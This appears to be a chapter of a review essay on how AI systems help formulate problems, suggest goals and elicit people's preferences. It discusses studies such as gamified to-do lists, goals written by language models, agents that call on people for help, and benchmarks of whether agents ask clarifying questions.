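Scientists have even more room than analysts because they can choose the question, instead of being handed a cooperative and a threshold. AI systems now suggest questions as well as answers. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose a way to record who did what. They work on information theory, the mathematics of how much information people can store or send, where language models have contributed to several recent results.

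Their scale for problem formulation has three levels. At F-0, a person gives the AI a target, such as a conjecture, precise enough that the AI only has to look for a solution. At F-1, a person supplies a field, a broad aim or a first question, and the AI proposes something that materially changes the direction of the research, such as a new conjecture or a smaller problem with important consequences. At F-2, the AI has only broad guidance about the field. The AI itself identifies the question and gives a substantive account of why it is new and important, before anyone selects it for further work.

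Suppose a researcher studies how to send messages over a noisy line. If the researcher asks a model to prove a stated bound, that is F-0. If the researcher asks how to improve the bound, and the model suggests that the real obstacle is a different quantity, which becomes the subject of the paper, that is F-1. If the researcher asks only for a worthwhile problem in communication, and the model gives one with an argument for its importance, that could be F-2.

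The level depends on where the decisive formulation came from, so an old and famous problem can be F-0 and an easy new one F-2. Tian and Narayanan deliberately set a high bar for F-2. An AI has not originated the question if it only restates a person's problem, produces a nearby variant or supplies a motivation afterwards. A claim of F-2 needs substantial evidence of what the person first asked and how the conversation then developed. The order of events matters because, once a proof exists, a model can write a persuasive case that almost any theorem is important.

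They treat formulating a problem as a separate stage from solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it to human readers. They also reject percentage splits of the work between people and machines, since time spent, text written and importance to the result would each give a different split. They think AI is changing the solution stage most directly, and that it is still unclear whether it will substantially influence formulation. They expect credit for formulating problems to count for more if machines produce more of the results.

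The scale depends on disclosure. Tian and Narayanan rely on researchers' public statements and on records such as programs and conversations, and they mark a classification with an asterisk when they had to infer it. In the farm trial, only 15 percent of analysts mentioned the agent when they justified a choice made within the last hour or so. Researchers writing up months of work will surely leave out some suggestions that changed its direction, though they may not intend to mislead anyone. A saved conversation is much better evidence than a statement in the acknowledgements, especially for telling F-0 from F-1, because the AI's contribution might be one sentence early on.

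The scale also suits mathematics better than data analysis. A theorem has a fixed statement, so readers can compare the question at the start with the question at the end. The agent that proposed yield per hectare did not present this as a new question, and the analyst could truthfully say that the cooperative had set the problem. The agent's proposal might still qualify under the wording of F-1, because it could change the direction of the result, but few analysts would think to report it.

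### Many scientists with the same assistant

When a scientist rejects nine of an AI's ideas and pursues the tenth, how independent that choice is depends on whether the scientist's standards stayed the same throughout. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, object that most systems for generating hypotheses treat scientists' ratings as a fixed gold standard. If the standard moves, a developer who trains a system on last month's ratings is training it to meet a standard that scientists no longer hold. A scientist can also come to approve of a question that they would have turned down before reading fifty others like it. That may be learning, since people do find out what is interesting by looking at examples, or it may only be familiarity, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

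Even if researchers' judgment is perfectly stable, AI suggestions can still lead a field to converge on the same ideas. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) points out that existing systems can improve the quality, novelty or variety of the ideas they generate without addressing what happens when a whole community of researchers uses them. A hundred laboratories could each receive much the same promising suggestion, suited to their skills, and none would notice a problem because the idea would be new to each of them.

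The experiments on product ideas and stories, in which AI improved each person's work but made the results more alike, give some reason to expect that AI will lead scientists to similar questions. This evidence is indirect, because scientists have rivals, referees and a strong incentive to be first, and a laboratory will often change topics if it learns that ten others are working on the same question. Laboratories usually learn this only when the first paper appears. A system that suggests topics could detect the overlap much earlier from its record of what it has suggested to others. Using that record to spread scientists across more questions would mean giving some of them their second-best question, and a scientist who asked for the best one might reasonably object.

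## Plans and subgoals set by an AI and carried out by a person

Someone who accepts a subgoal from an AI has less to work out than a scientist who accepts a research question and still has to find a way to answer it, because the AI has already decided what the person should do next. One clear example is a to-do list that awards points for each task, published in 2019 by Falk Lieder, then at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, and three colleagues. Lieder told Scientific American that the points give people "proximal, attainable goals" that show they are making progress.

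### How the points work

People put off hard projects because they take effort now and bring benefits later. Lieder's team wanted each step towards a worthwhile goal to feel rewarding at once.

The method gives every situation a value, V, which is the most a person can still expect to gain from that point on if they choose well. A student halfway through a thesis is in a more valuable situation than one who has not started, even though neither has a degree yet. The points for a step are its immediate reward, r, plus the change in this value:

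points = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation before the step and s′ is the situation after it. The full formula also multiplies V(s′) by a number slightly below 1 to allow for the chance that the project ends early.

The best available step always scores zero, and any worse step scores below zero. V(s) is the most the person can get from s, and they get it by taking the best step, which yields r now and leaves them with V(s′). For that step, r + V(s′) equals V(s), so subtracting V(s) gives zero. Someone who always chose the highest-scoring step without thinking ahead would therefore make the same choices as a perfect planner.

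Suppose a thesis is worth 100 to a student and takes three more steps, each with a reward of −10 for the effort. Its value is 70 at the start, 80 after one step and 90 after two. The deadline is so close that the student will lose the thesis by not writing today. If each action is scored by its immediate reward plus the change in value, writing today scores −10 + 80 − 70 = 0. Browsing the internet gives 2 in enjoyment but loses the thesis, so it scores 2 + 0 − 70 = −68. On immediate reward alone, browsing looks better, at 2 against −10.

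Now suppose the student has a sick parent, today is the only chance to visit, and the visit is worth 80. If the student never entered the visit, the system values it at 0 and scores it 0 + 0 − 70 = −70. The visit is the better choice, since 80 is more than 70, but the system ranks it below browsing.

| What the student does today | Points if the system doesn't know about the visit | Points if it does |
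|---|---|---|
| Writes | **0** | −10 |
| Browses | −68 | −78 |
| Visits the parent | −70 | **0** |

Adding the visit raises the starting value from 70 to 80, because the student's best option today is now worth 80. This lowers the score for writing and makes the visit the best step, although the arithmetic was correct both before and after the visit was added.

### What the proof covers

Points can easily reward the wrong behavior. If a system gave 50 points for starting a chapter and took none away for abandoning it, a student could collect points all week just by starting chapters. Lieder's team avoided this by using the shaping theorem from machine learning. The theorem shows that added points are guaranteed to leave the best course of action unchanged in every problem only if they come from differences in a value assigned to each situation, as the team's points do.

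The thesis example shows why. Over the three steps, the value changes by +10, +10 and −90, a total of −70. The last change is −90 because nothing remains to be gained once the student has collected the 100. Browsing changes the value by −70 in one step. Every complete plan loses the same 70, so the plans keep the same ranking and the student cannot earn extra points by taking a roundabout route.

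The researchers conclude that points calculated in this way will never encourage counterproductive behaviour. The theorem guarantees this only for the rewards in the system's model, which may not match what the student wants. The researchers also acknowledge that the calculation needs perfect knowledge of the situation and of the person's preferences, which may be unavailable. If the student has left out the visit, as business students left out about half of their own objectives, the points will steer them away from it every time they look at the list.

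A forgotten objective is also harder to notice in a to-do list with one number beside each task than in a table comparing two job offers. The person might see from the table that family time is missing, because it shows which objectives went into the totals, but the list doesn't show what went into its numbers.

### Four tests of the points

In the first experiment, 186 people played a game in which they flew an aeroplane between six cities, gaining or losing points on each flight. People tend to miss the best route because it includes a large loss. One group saw the true profits, and others saw profits with extra points added or subtracted, but everyone's score was based on the true profits. Finding the best route meant planning four flights ahead with the true profits, but comparing the next two flights with the computed points. The median player lost 18.75 points a round without help and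 gained 5 with the computed points. A cruder bonus for flying towards the most profitable city, with no penalty for flying away from it, did not help.

The second experiment, with 316 people, tested different ways of showing the points. Stars displayed separately from the money had no reliable effect, apparently because players had to add the two together. When the number of stars already included the money, the median result went from a loss of $0.73 a round to a gain of $0.17. Players in this group were told that they could earn the most by always taking the route with more stars. People therefore did well when they could follow one number, even without understanding the route.

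The last two experiments used a real to-do list. In one, 111 people could earn $20 by finishing five writing assignments within ten days.

| | No points | Simple points | Computed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all five assignments | 58.6% | 53.6% (same for every task) | 85.2% |
| Spent time on a project worth only $1 | 32.6% | 41.9% (more for longer tasks) | 11.1% |

Giving every task the same number of points did not help, so the benefit did not come from the game itself. Most of the benefit came at the beginning, when the share of people who completed a first assignment rose from 60 to 87 percent. Nearly everyone who completed one finished the rest.

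Computed points tend to be higher for harder tasks, so rewarding length alone might have worked as well. The last experiment tested this by giving people ten assignments in two projects of about equal length, one worth $20 and the other worth $1. Unlike points based on length, the computed points steered people away from the $1 project, because they were negative for its tasks. However, they did not reliably increase the share of people who finished the $20 project (42.2 percent, compared with 34.9 percent without points).

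These are good results for helping people carry out a plan. The size of the gain in the five-assignment experiment is uncertain, because each group had fewer than 30 people and the researchers ran the experiment only once due to its cost. More important for problem formulation, the experimenters in every case set the goal and decided how much reaching it was worth. They could calculate the value of each step because they knew that finishing was worth $20.

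The calculation accounted for participants' lives outside the experiment only through an estimate of what they could earn elsewhere. Someone who gave up on the essays to look after a child would count as a failure in the table, and someone who took on the $1 project because they liked its topics would count as having wasted their time.

People did not seem to mind the guidance. Those with computed points reported at least as much freedom as the others and no more intrusion, though only about 50 people answered these questions. Their acceptance is unsurprising, since they had signed up to earn money and the points helped them earn it.

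### Letting the system choose the goal

Lieder's group then tried the method on the earlier step of choosing which goal to pursue. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, describe an assistant that first asks users for the most important thing they want to get done in their lives and sets its value at 100 percent. Users then enter other goals, estimate each one's value relative to the first, break the goals into milestones and estimate the hours needed. The system ranks the milestones by points per hour and recommends the goal containing the top milestone.

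The researchers randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. The first received the system's recommendation. The second used the same application but received a goal picked at random from their own entries. The third had no application and chose their most important goal for the following week.

| | System's choice | Random choice | Person's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the suggestion (−3 to 3) | 0.61 | 0.57 | not applicable |
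| Median motivation to pursue the goal (out of 10) | 6.3 | 6 | 8 |
| Median hours they planned to spend on it next week | 2 | not reported | 8 |

People rated the system's choices as less useful and less interesting than the random choices or the goals people had chosen themselves. They also thought the system's choices fitted less well with their other goals. Those who received the system's choices were less inclined to use the application again than those who received random ones.

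Simon and Siebert cite this experiment as showing that people preferred random goals to AI-generated ones "across three different settings", which the original only partly supports. It was one experiment with three conditions, and in one of them nobody received a suggestion. The system picked from goals the users had typed in, although the paper's title may suggest that it wrote them. Each person saw only one kind of goal, so nobody compared a random goal with a computed one. People rated the random goals as more useful and interesting, but they were equally satisfied with both kinds and equally motivated to pursue them. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a language model can write good objectives.

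Lieder and colleagues' study shows how a formula can go wrong when its inputs seem reasonable. The researchers wanted to direct people towards important long-term goals, but points per hour mostly favoured whatever took the least time. Suppose a life goal is worth 100 and needs 2,000 hours, while an errand is worth 1 and needs two hours. The errand earns 0.5 per hour and the life goal 0.05, so the errand comes first. If the user really thinks the life goal is worth ten thousand times as much, the life goal should come first. But the interface asked for values between 1 and 100 percent, so users could rate one goal at most 100 times as valuable as another. The researchers suspect that this scale made it harder for people to convey how much more their biggest goals mattered.

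They also allow that the recommendations might be good and the ratings wrong, because people may be biased against goals that would help them. They note that people's attachment to their own choices can't explain why random picks did better. But they did not ask people why a suggestion was unhelpful or check later whether it had made them more productive.

The drop in motivation from 8 to about 6 has two possible causes. The researchers connect it with the need for autonomy, since people are more motivated by goals they choose themselves. But the people without the application rated the goal they had called most important, while the others rated one goal from a list of at least five, often not their favourite. Some of the drop would therefore occur even if people didn't care who chose the goal. Lieder and colleagues suggest letting users choose between the top recommendation and the others,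 which would help with both problems.

### Goals written by a model and followed for two weeks

People supplied the goals in that experiment. *Optimized but Unowned* found that people felt less committed to goals that a language model had written. The researchers recruited 470 American adults who had not made New Year's resolutions for 2026. All of them wrote at least 100 words reflecting on the past year. Half then read a definition of well-formed goals and wrote three of their own, each 30 to 50 words long. The others received three goals that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had written from their reflection, and retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing.

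Two weeks later, 332 people returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8 percent had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6 percent of those with the model's goals. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, because the people with the model's goals had rated them as easier. They also remembered their goals less accurately, although the model's versions contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

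The researchers conclude that people were less motivated because the goals did not feel like their own. In their statistical analysis, a weaker sense of ownership accounts for most or all of the difference in commitment, in confidence and in how important the goals seemed, and the quality of the writing accounts for none of it. They attribute this to who wrote the goals, because both groups began with the same reflection.

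Both groups started from the same reflection on the past year, whose questions deliberately avoided mentioning goals. But people writing their own goals could also draw on everything else they knew about themselves, including what they wanted, while the model had to infer this from about a hundred words. The study measured importance with the statement "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want", on which the model's goals averaged 4.92 out of 7 and people's own averaged 6.30. Some people given the model's goals may have been accurately reporting that those goals were not what they wanted.

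The lack of ownership and the lack of action may share a cause that has little to do with authorship. The statistical analysis can't separate them, because people rated ownership and commitment in the same session. To test authorship by itself, researchers could ask everyone to write rough goals, then have a model reword half of them without changing the aims. People who write their own goals may also pick something they are already doing, which makes it easier to report a concrete step two weeks later.

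The cause may not matter much to someone deciding whether to let a chatbot set their goals, since either way they would end up with a goal they were less likely to act on. The drop in commitment associated with lower ownership was about 55 percent larger for people well below average in general confidence in their abilities than for people well above average. The researchers worry that less confident people are also the most likely to ask an AI for help, but they base this on earlier research and did not measure it themselves.

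Failing to act on a goal you don't want isn't always bad. If the student with the sick parent had ignored the points and gone to visit, that would have been a good choice, even though the to-do list would have failed. A weak sense of ownership may protect people from plans that leave out something they care about. The computed points worked partly by overcoming people's reluctance, and they would do so whether it came from laziness or a better reason.

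### An agent that plans the work and calls on a person

The to-do list and the goal-writing model each gave people something to do and then left them to do it. An agent can also run the whole project and ask a person for help when it needs some. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Human Tool*, in which the agent can call on a person just as agents already call on software tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

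Tang and colleagues draw on a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of earlier experiments. The review found that combining people with AI tends to improve results when people working alone do better than the AI, and often worsens them when the AI does better. Tang and colleagues suspect that this happens because people usually have to manage the work, including dividing it up, writing requests and checking answers, even when the AI would be better at managing it.

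Before the study, each participant answered eight questions about their abilities, their knowledge, and how much authority they wanted to keep. The agent then broke the task into smaller and smaller steps and labelled each one as its own or as needing the person. It was supposed to call on the person for creativity, judgement, expertise, private information or preferences, and for decisions that required someone to give permission or take responsibility.

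Thirty-two people took part, half planning trips and half writing story outlines. Each person did one task with this system and a similar task with an ordinary setup, in which the person led and the model answered. Both versions used GPT-4o, and each session lasted 15 minutes.

| | Agent leads | Person leads |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning, accuracy | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Story outlines, score from a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
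| Story outlines, share of comparisons won (human raters) | 61% | 37% |
| Mental effort, story outlines | 70.6 | 87.9 |

Mental effort also fell in trip planning, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The paper reports gains of 14 percent in story scores and 19 percent in trip accuracy, but the first percentage is relative to the higher score and the second to the lower one. Relative to the lower score, the gain for stories is about 17 percent.

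It is less clear what produced the gains. Tang and colleagues describe the ability to call on the person as the only difference between the two versions. In practice, the difference also included a profile of the user, a procedure for breaking down the task, and instructions to be encouraging, use casual language and add the occasional joke or emoji. Any of these might have helped. A third version that gave the model the same planning procedure but left the person in charge would have been useful. The main text also reports only the significant results, so the overall results may be more mixed than they appear.

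The experimenters again supplied most of the objectives. One task was to plan a three-day trip from Las Vegas to Santa Maria for four people who had $3,700 to spend and liked American and Mediterranean food. A script scored each plan against limits such as the budget, so a plan could be rated accurate even if no one would enjoy the trip. Participants didn't have to take the trips, so the study can't show whether people would carry out the agent's plans more readily than the model's New Year goals.

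Unlike the points system, this agent can discover a missing objective by asking, and participants said it made better use of their preferences than the ordinary version (5.56 against 3.63 out of 7). But the agent chooses when to ask, and its instructions tell it to do so when a step depends on a personal preference. This works for choosing a restaurant because the plan already includes dinner. A traveller who wants an hour alone each afternoon may never be asked about it, because no step in the plan depends on that preference. The eight questions don't reveal it either, since they cover how clear a person's travel preferences are, not what they are.

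Tang and colleagues argue that people kept their sense of authorship because their answers shaped the result. Their evidence comes from interviews, in which one writer felt that the system had preserved the intended storyline while improving its structure, but other participants felt "carried along" by the strong guidance. The researchers suggest adding brief checkpoints where people can take more control. A checkpoint would help most before the agent divides up the work, because at later ones people would be approving steps towards a goal that is already fixed.

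### Using AI as a coach

An AI can also let the person choose the goal and help them express it. *Optimized but Unowned* describes two studies of this approach by Schimpf and colleagues. In one, chatbots guided people through setting their own goals and plans, and some versions added suggestions or feedback. People wrote better goals and more specific plans, but here too they were no more committed to them or determined to act, even though they had chosen the goals themselves.

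In one study, an AI coach helped people with career goals. After two weeks they had made more progress than people with no support, but no more than people who had answered a matching written questionnaire. Unlike the questionnaire, the coach made people feel accountable to somebody. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from answering the questions, which doesn't require an AI.

Being accountable to a coach, like the points, could help the student finish the thesis. It could also make the student feel guilty about spending the day with a sick parent, unless one of the coach's questions had brought up the visit. Two weeks of progress on the thesis would look like success in either case.

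## Systems that ask people what they want

A system that asks people what they want, as a coach does, controls only the questions and leaves the objectives to them. Decision analysts interviewed people this way long before language models existed, and their interviews show what good questions have to do.

### How a decision analyst asks

Keeney's *Value-focused thinking* describes several techniques for drawing out people's objectives. An analyst might use four of them with the person who has two job offers.

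| Device | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wish list | If you could have anything you wanted from a job, what would it be? | More money and a firm people have heard of |
| Problems | What is wrong with the job you have now? | I never know when I'll get home |
| Consequences | Imagine you took offer A a year ago. What do you regret? | I've missed most of my daughter's matches |
| Other people's viewpoints | What would your partner say about offer A? | That I'd be no use at weekends |

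I made up the answers, but they show why an analyst would ask for more than a wish list. The wish list produced pay and prestige again, while the other three questions all drew answers about family time without mentioning it.

The analyst then asks "why is that important?" about each answer. The job-seeker says that a well-known firm would look good on a résumé and, when asked again, that this would lead to a better-paid job later. Prestige is then only a means to pay. Getting home on time matters because it would mean having dinner with the children. When the analyst asks why that matters, the job-seeker says that it just does. An answer like that usually marks a fundamental objective. The analyst can also ask how else the job-seeker could get more time with the children, which may produce new options.

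Asking "Why?" puts pressure on people to have a reason. Someone who enjoys status may be embarrassed to say so and claim to want prestige for their résumé instead. The analyst would then wrongly cross prestige off the list. Interviews also don't guarantee a complete list, as the gaps in the Seagate executives' lists showed.

### When a question is worth asking

A good interviewer also has to choose what to ask next. Decision theory has a rule for this, the value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in the 1960s. A question is worth asking if the answer could change the decision and the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of answering.

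Suppose offer A means long hours, and a system assigns a 50% chance that family time matters to the job-seeker as much as pay and prestige do, and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. In the first case, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.77. In the second, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.70. Without asking, the system should recommend B, which scores 0.73 on average. If it asks, it can recommend B in the first case and A in the second, for an average of 0.78. Asking therefore raises the average score by about 0.05. If the two jobs had similar hours, A would score higher whatever the answer, so asking would not improve the recommendation.

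A system can calculate the value of asking about an objective only if it already treats that objective as possible. If the designers never thought of family time, the system assigns no value to asking about it. An open question such as "What else matters to you?" avoids this problem, but nobody can calculate its value without listing the possible answers.

### Letting a language model choose

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023, skip the calculation and rely on the model's judgement. Their method, generative active task elicitation, gives a language model the conversation so far and tells it to ask whatever would reveal most beyond what it already knows. They tested three kinds of question:

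- An invented example for the person to judge, such as whether they would read an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine".
- A yes-or-no question, such as whether they enjoy reading about health.
- An open question, such as what they do in their free time and why they like it.

They had also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself or lost track of the task.

The experiment had 388 participants, who each spent up to five minutes on one task with one method. The tasks were to convey which news articles they would like to read, when they thought it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what they thought a valid email address looks like. In each task, one group wrote a prompt describing their views instead of answering questions. GPT-4, which had also asked the questions, then estimated how likely each person was to say yes to each test case. If it gave an article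 a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 if the person wanted to read the article and 0.2 if they didn't. The main measure was how much this score improved over the five minutes, with more credit for improving early.

Open questions did significantly better than written prompts for news and email addresses, and about as well for the loaf of bread. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or say yes or no.

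Some of the advantage was speed. When Li and colleagues compared only the predictions at the end of the five minutes, the questions still generally did better, but not always by a statistically significant margin. When a newer model, GPT-4o, made predictions from the same conversations, open questions kept their lead for news but fell behind for email addresses. Each group had only 19 to 31 people, so I would rely only on the result for news.

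For email addresses, the prompts people wrote made the predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People who described their taste in news rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, then at 3.9 after seeing the test articles. Like the mechanics with the pruned fault tree, they didn't notice the gaps until they were shown what was missing.

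The experiment measured whether a model could predict what people would say, not whether it could help them decide. A system that leaves out family time could learn to predict correctly that the job-seeker will pick offer A, because the job-seeker hasn't considered family time either.

### Whether agents ask without being told to

The model in that experiment had instructions to ask questions, but an agent with a job to do has to notice for itself that something is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's V4 models, in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and kept to the original constraints.

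| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered the agent's questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Averaged over all the incomplete requests, agents asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. The software around the model may therefore affect whether a person is asked a question as much as the model does.

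Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate. For each run in which an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result for the same model, harness and task with complete instructions. This estimate is generous because it assumes one question would recover everything missing from the instructions.

The estimates also show where agents asked questions. The success rate can't rise by more than the share of runs in which agents asked, so a gain of 24 points means that they asked in at least 24 percent of the runs with no goal. For missing constraints, the gain of 3.2 points suggests about 4 percent. This makes sense because an agent without a goal doesn't know what to produce, while an agent without the constraints has what looks like a complete request. The zero in the table is a little unfair, since it comes from judging agents by rules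 they had never seen. But a forgotten objective is much more like a missing constraint than a missing goal, because the request still looks complete, as when someone asks an agent to choose the better job on pay and prestige.

### Asking too late

Timing may matter as well. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied the missing information at fixed points in an agent's work. They report that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10 percent of the work, but their figures support this on only one of three sets of tasks. The table shows the chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

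| When the agent learned the goal | MCP-Atlas (using tools) | TheAgentCompany (office work) | SWE-Bench Pro (fixing code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The steep fall on MCP-Atlas is based on 18 task-model pairs. On the code tasks, learning the goal very late was still much better than never learning it, and the office tasks were too hard to show any effect of timing. Asking about the goal early is still good advice, if only because asking takes much less effort than redoing work.

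In tests of 100 sessions each on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came nearly halfway through. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded only 3 percent of the time, compared with Claude's 11 percent, so more questions aren't necessarily better, although the two models differ in other ways too. All three models are now old, but the low rates in *AM-Bench* come from models released this summer.

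These tests are limited because they assume that somebody already has the full answer and left part of it out of the message. In Gulati and colleagues' sessions, a simulated user replied with exactly the missing information. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a language model plays the user and reveals only what the tested model asks for. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that asks about an incomplete task gets the complete goal. But the job-seeker had not considered family time, so they would answer a question like "which criteria should I use?" with just pay and prestige.

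Simulated users may also be a poor substitute for people on questions of value. When Li and colleagues had language models play the participants, the results roughly matched those from real people on news recommendation and email address validation, but not on when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

### Explanations turned into questions

A system that already has a view can also ask people a question instead of telling them its view. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Suppose a statement claims that a new mayor reduced crime because crime fell after the mayor was hired. An AI giving an ordinary explanation would say that the timing doesn't prove the mayor caused the fall. An AI using the question version would ask whether crime could have fallen for some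 other reason. People spotted flawed statements significantly more often with the questions than with explanations or no help, even though the system giving the explanations was always right. The MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, adds that the questions made people more eager to check other sources.

Later work gives this some support. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI helped people follow its correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones, while written and visual explanations made no significant difference. *Questions* (2025) offers designers a taxonomy of questions, partly inspired by Socratic ones, for systems that prompt people to reflect. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique to designers but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with actual users.

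People may not keep the benefit once they stop using the AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged news items and discussed them with an AI. Participants did 21 percent better with the AI, but their unaided judgement of new items was 15.3 percent worse in the fourth week than at the start. This AI discussed the items instead of only asking about them, so a system that only asks questions might do better.

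Both experiments used statements or news items with a right answer, and the question included a hint towards it, but objectives have no right answer. In the farm trial, the agent could have asked whether a farm that grows ten times as much should count ten times as much, instead of arguing for one side. I suspect that more analysts would then have thought about whose gains they were counting, but nobody has tested this.

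### What a question puts in and leaves out

A question also conveys information. People tend to believe statements more if they have seen them before. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, found in three preregistered experiments that phrasing the information as a question reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. So a system that asks "does it matter to you that the firm is well known?" may still give people some impression that it should. The study of computer buyers that Weber and Johnson describe also suggests this.

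Li and colleagues looked for signs that the model's questions influenced people's judgments and didn't find any. People who had answered the questions said yes to each test case about as often as people who had written prompts. This is reassuring, but it compares group averages, which would hardly move if questions about stealing bread made some people stricter and others more lenient. Participants also reported that the questions raised things they hadn't considered, particularly for the bread and the email addresses, so the questions did affect what people thought about.

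Leaving things out is probably the bigger danger. In one conversation, an open model called Mixtral learned that a participant loved post-apocalyptic fiction. It asked about the fiction's links to emergency planning, food storage and water purification, and was still on the subject more than ten turns later, although its instructions told it to cover many topics without going into depth. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the model asked whether running could build resilience for a post-apocalyptic emergency. A job-seeker who mentions pay first could likewise be asked careful questions about bonuses, pensions and share options, and end up with a long list that covers only money.

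That participant was also clearly tired of the subject. The effort ratings from this experiment cover only five minutes, and *Engaging with AI* warns that questions can lead people to overthink or to rely on the AI too little. Simulated users never get tired, so benchmarks that use them don't measure fatigue. Predictions in Li and colleagues' study improved quickly and then levelled off, but that isn't necessarily a reason to stop early. A model can predict someone's answers well long before the person has run out of objectives, and the students who had to keep going after a warning found several more.

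An experiment could help determine how many questions to ask. Researchers could randomly assign people to answer five, ten or twenty questions about a decision they actually face, while another group lists objectives on their own for the same amount of time. They would then record how many people gave up, how short the answers became, and how many objectives people had missed but recognised on a master list. They could also vary whether the model asks first about pay or family, to measure how much the opening question affects which objectives people list.

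### Repairing a difference of frame

Sometimes a person and an AI use the same words but frame the task differently. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) give the example of a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person imagines bold shapes and very little text, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. If the person replies "less childish", the AI may change the colours and leave all the text in place.

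Subramonyam and colleagues suggest letting people correct the AI's interpretation of a request as well as its output. Someone asking for a poster can add information about the situation, for example that children will see it from across a hallway. They can suggest a different comparison, such as a children's museum instead of a birthday party. They can also change the frame directly by saying that readability matters more than novelty. All of this is easier if the AI first states which qualities it thinks matter. The framework came from reading, worked examples and more than 200 hours of discussion, so it offers a vocabulary for designing such systems but not yet evidence that they work.

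Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, give similar advice, based on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners. They found that people usually do most of the work of spotting and fixing misunderstandings, even in long exchanges that look like teamwork. Some teams reduce this work by having the system restate its assumptions before continuing. This too is a framework drawn from people's accounts, without a comparison of teams whose systems do this and teams whose systems don't.

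A system might restate the job-seeker's problem as "I am comparing these two offers on pay and prestige, and assuming that you will leave your present job". This takes a few seconds to read and could remind the job-seeker that staying is possible, which neither offer's score would show. It is less likely to remind them of family time, because it doesn't mention it. Reviewing their own lists barely helped the MBA students either. The restatement would probably work better if it included the warning that did help them, and then asked what was missing.
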